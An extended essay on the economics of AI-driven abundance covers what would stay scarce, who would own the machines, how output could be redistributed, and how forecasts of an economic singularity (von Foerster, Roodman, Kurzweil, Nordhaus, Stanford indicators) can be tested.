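In the best-known forecast of abundance, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He expected that, without major wars or a large rise in population, humanity would by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come close. He thought most people would still need a little work to feel content, so he suggested sharing the remaining work through a fifteen-hour week.

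Keynes was right about income, even though the world then had a major war and its population roughly quadrupled. Growth of 2 percent a year has made Americans about 6.7 times as rich as they were in 1930. But he was wrong about work, since a full-time job in a rich country still takes around 40 hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

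Inequality only partly explains why most people still work far more than 15 hours a week. If pay is proportional to hours, an average American who worked 15 hours a week instead of 40 would still earn about two and a half times the average income of 1930. Some people can't cut their hours that much, because employers rarely offer such jobs and rents are high. But well-paid professionals, who could most easily afford to, often work longer hours than everyone else. People's wants seem to have grown with their incomes, which is evidence against any forecast that a fixed amount of output will be enough.

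### The promises of 2026

More recent optimists base their case on machines. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani argued that automation, solar power, asteroid mining and biotechnology would make labour, energy and materials extremely cheap. He didn't expect markets to spread the benefits, and wanted the state to provide free services such as housing, transport and health care.

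Elon Musk expects private companies to bring abundance to everyone. In January he told the World Economic Forum that economic output would equal the number of robots times their average productivity. He predicted that robots would outnumber people and "saturate human needs" (Euronews, 2026). In July he said that money wouldn't matter by 2036. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

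In September Musk predicted a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade and said they would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore (2026) observed in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* that Musk keeps pushing back the date of this abundance. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* that in December Musk promised "universal epic income" within five to ten years.

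Tesla began early production of its Optimus robot in October and aims to make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or roughly a million a year. If it met that target and then doubled production every year, it would have made a billion robots by about the end of 2037. Musk's forecast is therefore roughly consistent with his production plan, but only if production doubles about nine times in a row for a product that Tesla has barely started to make. Musk had earlier said that Tesla would make about 10,000 of the robots by the end of 2025, which Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, counts among his failed predictions.

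### How much would be enough

Binder thinks output could double three to four times within a decade or so of full automation, which would give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. By then, though, people might also want custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, so the economy should aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits rather than abundance. The evidence on income and wellbeing is mixed. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that Americans' reported happiness kept rising with income, even well above the middle of the income range, though each equal gain in happiness took a larger increase in dollars.

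People might also have to get by with less at first, because investors would bid up the prices of physical goods. In Binder's example, a robot would normally pay for itself in six weeks. An investor willing to wait a year to recover the money could therefore pay almost nine times the robot's usual cost, and would easily outbid a family that wanted a car made with the same steel, motors and battery. Prices would stay high until factories had made enough machine tools to expand supply.

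If investment in robots cut the consumed share of American output from four fifths to half, consumption would fall by more than a third, and total output would have to grow 60 percent for people to consume as much as before. If output doubled every five years, that would take about three and a half years. Idle factories could fill some of the gap, and the owners of new machines might choose to invest less.

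Electricity could stay expensive for longer. Musk called it the limiting factor for AI and put the growth of supply outside China at no more than about 4 percent a year. At that rate, supply would take nearly 18 years to double, compared with about four years in the boom that Binder describes. Meanwhile, households would bid against factories and data centres for power.

### What stays scarce

Bare land is less scarce than it seems. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. Robots could put up buildings cheaply, and better transport could bring more places within reach of a city. But robots couldn't make more of the world's most beautiful beach, and the very rich would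 bid up its price. Solar panels and robot factories might eventually compete for ordinary land too.

Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, such as food, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting the need lifts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that meet relative needs, and compared pursuing them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, where nobody sees any better if everyone does it. If employers use degrees to pick out the top tenth of applicants, sending everyone to university won't get more people into the top tenth.

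People want some positional goods for reasons other than vanity. A family may want a cottage on a lake only because the lake is quiet, and lose that quiet when a hundred other families can afford cottages there. Musk argues that abundance makes people more equal, because even he can't buy a better phone than anyone else. His argument holds for phones, which factories make by the million, but not for homes with good views, where he can still outbid other buyers.

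Human services would also remain scarce. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why they keep getting more expensive. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in his day, while factory workers produce far more per hour than they did then. Because musicians could take other jobs, their pay has to rise roughly in line with everyone else's, even though they don't produce more music.

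In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each worker either makes goods or looks after children. Both jobs pay the same wage, and people want one good for every hour of childcare.

| Goods made per hour of factory work | Price of an hour of childcare | Factory workers | Goods, and hours of childcare, produced each hour | Share of spending on childcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 good | 50 | 50 of each | 50% |
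| 10 | 10 goods | 9 | 91 of each | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 goods | 0.1 | 99.9 of each | 99.9% |

A thousandfold improvement in the factories only doubles what people get. Jones expects weak links to delay the gains from AI in the same way. This result depends on the extreme assumption that people consume goods and childcare in fixed proportions. If they always spent half their money on goods and half on childcare, the tenfold improvement would give them 500 goods an hour, but still only 50 hours of childcare.

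The effect of expensive services depends on whether people still earn wages. Workers can afford childcare as easily as before, because an hour's wage still buys an hour of it, but for someone who lives on a fixed allowance of goods, the price has risen tenfold or a thousandfold.

Musk expects robots to teach, mind children and look after elderly parents. If people accept this, care will get cheaper along with everything else that machines provide. But more production can't help much if people insist on human carers, because on average people can't receive more hours of human care than they give.

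Attention is limited in the same way. AI could increase the number of songs a thousandfold without increasing the number of human listeners. If people spend an average of three hours a day on what others have written, sung or filmed, the average person can get only three hours a day of other people's attention.

### Who owns the machines

Scarcity can also persist because of how people divide what they produce. The world's farms already grow more than enough calories for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry.

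Most people now get their share of output by working for pay. Once a robot can do the same job, its cost limits what a person can charge. A $30,000 robot that worked 8,000 hours a year for five years would cost 75 cents an hour, before electricity, repairs and computing. People could earn more than a robot's full cost only where customers preferred a human or robots were in short supply. A low wage would buy more if goods were cheap, but cheap goods wouldn't lower the rent on land.

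Musk's solution is for people to rent robots. He said in December that a contractor with 20 robots could earn 20 times as much, and would need no capital as long as the jobs paid more than the lease. That would work well for the first contractor to try it, but once every contractor could rent 20 robots, they would undercut one another until a job paid little more than the lease. The gains would go to customers and the robots' owners.

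Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make inequality extreme. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

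They think the real outcome could be worse than 0.75, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would gain little from automation. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Poor countries would also suffer, because they have been catching up by combining imported machines with underused labour, and that advantage would disappear if nobody needed the labour.

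The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under very special conditions. Either people must have no comparative advantage in anything, or the return on machines must stay high however many there are. Shortages of land or energy could lower that return, and so could rapid progress, by making last year's machines obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there.

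Such a rise would not necessarily make workers poorer. If labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent while output grew tenfold, total wages would still be five times as high as today. They would fall below today's level only if labour's share dropped under 6 percent. Albrecht's argument is strong for an economy that still needs some human work, but it applies less to one in which robots can do every job for a dollar an hour.

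### Ways to share the output

If output per person rose tenfold, a tax of a tenth of it could give everyone as much as the average person produces today, so redistribution would take a much smaller share of output than it would now. Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer need to leave people most of their earnings to encourage hard work.

Many governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, so they would have to find another source of revenue once AI displaces workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think consumption taxes could become the main one. A flat consumption tax leaves owners free to reinvest, so it needn't slow growth, but the owners who consume least would keep increasing their share of the machines. Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would spread ownership more widely but slow growth.

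Investors can also move capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new investment in the other and earns a 5 percent return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. If machines returned 100 percent a year, this would take no more than a year. Land can't move, but owners of natural resources now receive only about 5 percent of income, which limits the revenue a tax on them could raise.

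At a later stage, AI systems might hold and accumulate resources themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking less now leaves more to grow. How much to take depends on how heavily people discount the future.

Public ownership is another possibility. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and a country could do the same with shares in automated industry. Suppose a public fund owned 10 percent of the machines, and all machines returned 80 percent a year. If the fund paid out half its returns while private owners reinvested everything, its dividend would grow 29-fold in ten years, giving its beneficiaries plenty of goods. But its share of the machines would fall from 10 percent to less than 1, leaving them very little say in how the economy is run.

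### States that no longer need their people

Binder worries more about that loss of influence than about any shortage of goods. Full automation, he writes, "could make every state a petrostate", and rulers with robot factories and robot troops might no longer need most people.

Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it now saves most of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that institutions can last if they exist before the wealth arrives. But Norway's case is only a partial test, because its government still depends on citizens for labour and defence.

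Trammell and Patel think that democracy could outlast the need for workers. They argue that people may have power both because production needs them and because they can do a lot of damage, and that AI might spread this ability widely. The threat of damage is an uncomfortable basis for a political system, especially since a robot army could make revolts easier to suppress. Trammell and Patel also compare keeping power widely shared to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared. But unlike exercise, which anyone can choose to do, keeping a share of political power requires the cooperation of people who might prefer to take it.

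All this is a reason to settle the terms early, while governments still need workers and voters can still bargain. But Albrecht warns that capital taxes hurt workers as long as labour matters, because less investment means lower wages. A commitment made now that takes effect later would avoid much of this conflict. One example is the windfall clause, a company's promise to share its profits if they become enormous. Its value depends on the institutions that would enforce it.

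### Life after material want

Keynes feared that people without economic cares would have a collective "nervous breakdown", because the struggle to survive had shaped all their instincts. He thought the idle rich of his day were a depressing example.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology can do nearly everything. Losing jobs would be the easier problem, because people could turn to hobbies, sport and raising children. But many of these have a practical purpose too, and if machines served it better, people would run short of useful things to do. There would be less reason to go running if a pill kept you just as fit, or to tutor your own child if a machine taught better and the child preferred it.

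Bostrom's answers include pleasure, absorbing experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, or take part in traditions and relationships where a substitute would not be acceptable. For example, a hospital patient may want a visit from a particular friend even if a robot nurse provides excellent care. Retired people provide some evidence that life without a job can go well, but most of them have already had a career and still have many practical tasks.

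### Which kinds of scarcity could end

Ending extreme poverty is feasible even without an industrial explosion, since average world income is already roughly twenty times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. Explosive growth would make it much easier to afford. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that its donors gave a little over $200 billion in aid in 2024, about a third of 1 percent of their income. If their income grew tenfold and they gave the same share, their aid would equal about $7 a day for each of the roughly 800 million people below the line. Much of today's aid never reaches these people, so donors would also have to change how they give it.

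One test of whether abundance spreads by itself would be how much the incomes of the poorest fifth rise during the first few doublings of output. If they barely rose while output grew eightfold, Musk's view would be wrong and Khosla's condition would matter a great deal.

Ending necessary work is less certain, because robots would have to be able to do every essential job and people would have to accept them. Researchers could test acceptance by offering families a choice between human and robot carers of similar skill and measuring how much more they would pay for a human. If the premium were small and shrank as families got used to the robots, that would suggest that little necessary work would remain for people. If it stayed large, there would be plenty of paid work for those willing to do it, though they might no longer need the money.

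Nothing could end all scarcity, because only one person can come first in a race and only a few families can live on the same quiet bay. Virtual copies of the bay might satisfy people who want the view, but not those who want the real place to themselves.

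## Whether forecasts of a singularity can be tested

Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering can be checked in 2036, but that will be too late for people who need to plan for it. To test such a forecast earlier, they have to compare its curve or model with what has happened so far. A forecast from 1960 shows that a curve can fit the past and still be badly wrong about the future.

### The day population was due to become infinite

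In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* about a "doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the number of people on Earth would become infinite. They had collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The reasoning was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits on its growth. Each person's contribution to growth then rises with population size. In the standard growth equation, r is about 2.

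The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years, too wide to support an exact day. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
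| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the second half of the 1970s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to about the same time.

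But the total population was still larger than the formula predicted, because it had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. People who compared only the totals therefore missed the failure for nearly two decades after it appeared in the growth rate.

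The formula failed because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. For most of history, more output had meant more people. David Roodman's 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy describes how this pattern reversed in the last century or so, as living standards rose and birth rates fell. No one could have predicted from the 1960 data how far the reversal would go.

The 1960 paper also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted its doomsday date from the population data of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The forecasts steadily converged on an event that didn't happen, so agreement between successive forecasts from one model is poor evidence that the model is right.

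Yakovenko has since fitted a new hyperbola that matches world population from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. He adds a term that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in that year. The United Nations estimates that the population is already about 8.3 billion and expects it to grow until the 2080s. Yakovenko used slightly lower figures from the World Bank, but his forecast of a peak looks likely to fail too.

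### Ten thousand years of output

Economists have found a similar pattern in output. Michael Kremer reported in 1993 that, over the very long run, growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population, as Ord recounts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that they rose in much the same way with the size of the world economy. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Higher output no longer leads to more people because birth rates have fallen, but the cycle could resume if output went into machines that did people's work.

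Roodman (2026) fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model fits well, and in its projections an explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55. This means that each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long.

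The recent past fits this less well, because world growth has slowed since the 1960s instead of speeding up. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model leaves out for simplicity, and that including this would delay the projected explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

The early data are also weak. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economists mostly estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by an income near subsistence. A curve fitted to ancient output is therefore largely fitted to ancient population, and provides little independent support for the pattern that failed in the 1970s.

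The growth rate might instead have jumped a few times, when farming and then industry arrived, and been fairly steady in between. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history this way in 2000, as a sum of exponential curves. Roodman objects that, taken literally, this sum implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, including future ones, were present from the start. That is a fair criticism of the formula but not of the idea that growth comes in jumps. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, which seems right.

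Roodman's conclusions are more modest than his projected date of 2047. He argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Both claims could be true even if the date is far off.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's curves are based on technology rather than population. One of his best-known charts takes milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long ago each occurred against the time until the next. The points lie close to a straight line that leads to the present. But people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any such list would produce a similar line, and a historian in 1900 could have drawn one that led to 1900.

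His predictions for specific years are a better test. In 2010 he judged that 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the plan to dismantle Mercury, later scored largely the same predictions and found just over 40 percent true or mostly true. The gap shows that scores for vague predictions depend heavily on who assigns them. Another group of volunteers scored his predictions for 2019 and found about a quarter true or mostly true and about two thirds false or mostly false.

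Kurzweil made both sets in 1999, and the longer-range set did much worse. In many of its misses, he expected developments too early. But he also predicted that year that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Many experts thought this absurd at the time, and it now looks much more reasonable than their own forecasts. A forecaster can therefore be right about the main trend despite getting most details wrong.

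The economic part of Kurzweil's argument is hard to test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that he has been reluctant to translate his ideas about accelerating progress into economic growth figures. Without such figures, neither 2 percent nor 20 percent growth in the 2030s would clearly prove him wrong.

### Nordhaus's tests

To make the idea testable, the economist William Nordhaus worked out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what national statistics should look like if information technology were about to cause explosive growth. He tested six predictions on American data and concluded that the singularity was not near. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported on three of his indicators and several new ones.

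| Prediction | What Nordhaus found | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Still rising |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers | Not tracked |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Falling slightly relative to output | Left out as ambiguous |
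| Information technology makes up most capital | Rising, but over a century away | Still rising |
| Wage growth speeds up | Slowing | Not tracked |

Nordhaus got his long time spans by extending the trends in a straight line, which is an odd way to test for an acceleration. In his own simulation, growth becomes obviously explosive only once capital receives about 80 percent of income, so the theory predicts a slow start. His tests were good evidence that no explosion was under way, but weak evidence about whether one would begin within decades.

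The tests also depend on the model behind them. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. But Trammell and other Stanford researchers dropped the prediction about the ratio of capital to output because they think the ratio could rise or fall. Machines might multiply before they raise output much, which would raise the ratio, but each machine would later produce more, which would lower it. A failed test may therefore be evidence against one version of the explosion and for another.

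Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) rates six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, with no decisive evidence overall. In May, seven were neutral and three mild. The change came from real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation), which should rise before an explosion in economic growth because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

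Under this method, any indicator that was already rising will eventually be rated "strong" if its trend continues. The researchers simulate how each indicator would have varied if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and call a reading strong if it is above 95 percent of the simulations. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both rising long before modern AI. Even if none of the twelve indicators had moved from its 2010 level, two or three would have reached at least a mild rating by chance. Six did, but several of those six overlap.

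The most useful new indicator is the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of machines, counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose a company sells a circuit board for $100. It pays $30 in wages, earns $20 on its own machines and spends $50 on parts, and half the value of those parts went to the owners of machines. Machine owners then receive $20 plus $25, or 45 percent of the price. At 100 percent, no part of the price would pay for human work, which would be good evidence that machines could make the product and all its inputs by themselves. For electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling.

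People also read the same productivity figures differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that a productivity revival had begun. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, cited a survey in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain. In July the lab's tracker still rated productivity growth as neutral. All three can be right if a few companies have gained a lot and most have barely started.

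### What forecasters expect

Surveys of experts don't narrow the range much. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Doing every task should include doing every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording. The survey also predates most of the advances of the past three years.

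*Explosive growth from AI automation* gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100, but noted that informal polls suggested economists were less inclined to expect it. It warned against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models to conditions where nobody has tested them.

Superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, have underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

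This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress in mathematics and programming. It is a weaker reason to expect fast progress in factories, because forecasts about self-driving cars and Musk's robots have been too optimistic. Correcting for past errors should therefore move forecasts for AI research earlier, but not necessarily forecasts for automated mines.

### Why early acceleration looks like steady growth

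Even a perfect record of AI progress might not reveal acceleration in time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate in the steady case, while in the accelerating case each one makes the next arrive sooner.

Their test favors the observer, who sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer only has to say whether there is acceleration, with at most a 5 percent chance of error.

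Forecasts of a singularity are difficult to test because the waits between improvements are random. If improvements arrive every 4.5 months on average, a wait of one month or of ten is quite common. In the paper's example, where r is 1.39, an improvement that doubles AI's ability raises the average arrival rate by only 31 percent, so one or two short waits could easily be luck.

The evidence does build up quickly. After k improvements, the accelerating case is k steps ahead of the steady one, and what each new wait reveals grows with the square of that lead. The total therefore grows with the cube of the number of improvements. For small steps, the number needed is about

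n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. If the steps are eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many.

The table shows results for an AI whose ability initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The last column gives the average time left before the model's ability becomes infinite.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to a verdict | Average time left |
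|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

If progress comes in many small steps, an ideal observer would notice the acceleration with more than half the time to the singularity still left. If it comes in doublings, AI would be 512 times as capable and progress about eleven times as fast by the time the observer noticed. Li and colleagues say these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

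Knowing that growth is accelerating doesn't give a date for the explosion either. If growth proceeds by doublings, there is a 90 percent chance that the time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time, and this range stays just as wide in relative terms as the explosion gets closer. To be 95 percent sure of finishing twelve months of preparation in time, a government would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late.

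Real observers have much less information. They see papers and product releases, and nobody agrees on what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The number of manuscripts would be a poor measure of how many useful ideas they contained. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic also doesn't show whether the pace is still rising.

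The model also leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. With any fixed delay added, growth can still be very fast, but ability never becomes infinite, which agrees with Ord's theorem about generation times.

### Which past to compare with

Forecasters who distrust models often ask how frequently similar things have happened before, but the answer depends on what they count as similar. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Forecasters therefore expect constant growth to continue if they look at the shorter period, but another acceleration if they look at the longer one.

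Some rough arithmetic shows how much the choice matters for the next 25 years.

- Growth has transformed itself twice in about 12,000 years, with farming and with industry. At that rate, the chance of another transformation in 25 years is about 0.4 percent.
- Hanson estimated that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, so it went through roughly eleven doublings before industry arrived. The modern world economy doubles about once in 25 years. Counting in doublings instead of years gives a chance of about 9 percent.
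- A standard rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 150 years without an explosion, it gives about 14 percent.
- Roodman's projection gives more than 50 percent.

The first three estimates use no information about AI, and the fourth uses none directly, so they are reasonable starting points but poor final answers. There is also no direct precedent, because no economy has ever had machines that could do all its work. The estimates would be far more reliable if they could draw on more than one history of farming and industrial revolutions.

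Parts of the scenario have precedents, though. Factories have expanded in wartime, chip makers have met surging demand, and companies have automated single tasks. Forecasts about these parts can prove wrong within a few years, so they provide a fairer test than a forecast about the whole scenario.

### Six indicators

The table shows the reading to expect for each indicator over the next decade or so under each of the three views. People who find the subject too speculative mostly don't predict numbers, so the last column describes results that would support their doubts. The thresholds are approximate. The first three indicators should change before the others if an explosion is coming.

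| Indicator | Growth explodes | Bottlenecks keep growth slow | Too speculative to guide action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time AI takes to make equal improvements without extra computing power | Gets shorter each time | Gets longer once AI does most of the research | Researchers can't agree on what counts as equal |
| Human hours per robot, from the mine to the repair shop | Fall towards zero | Fall, then level off at repairs and wiring | Good figures exist only for final assembly |
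| Capital's share of the price of electronics, through the whole supply chain | Climbs towards 100% | Stays roughly flat as scarce human work earns more | Moves mainly with chip makers' profits |
| Machine-tool output | Doubles in about a year, then doubles again | Grows by a fifth a year or less despite full order books | Booms and then falls back, as in past investment cycles |
| Ten-year real interest rates | Rise far above their past range | Rise by a point or two at most | Follow government borrowing more than AI |
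| Growth in output per hour worked | Passes 10% a year | Stays around 2% to 3% a year | Changes direction whenever statisticians revise the data |
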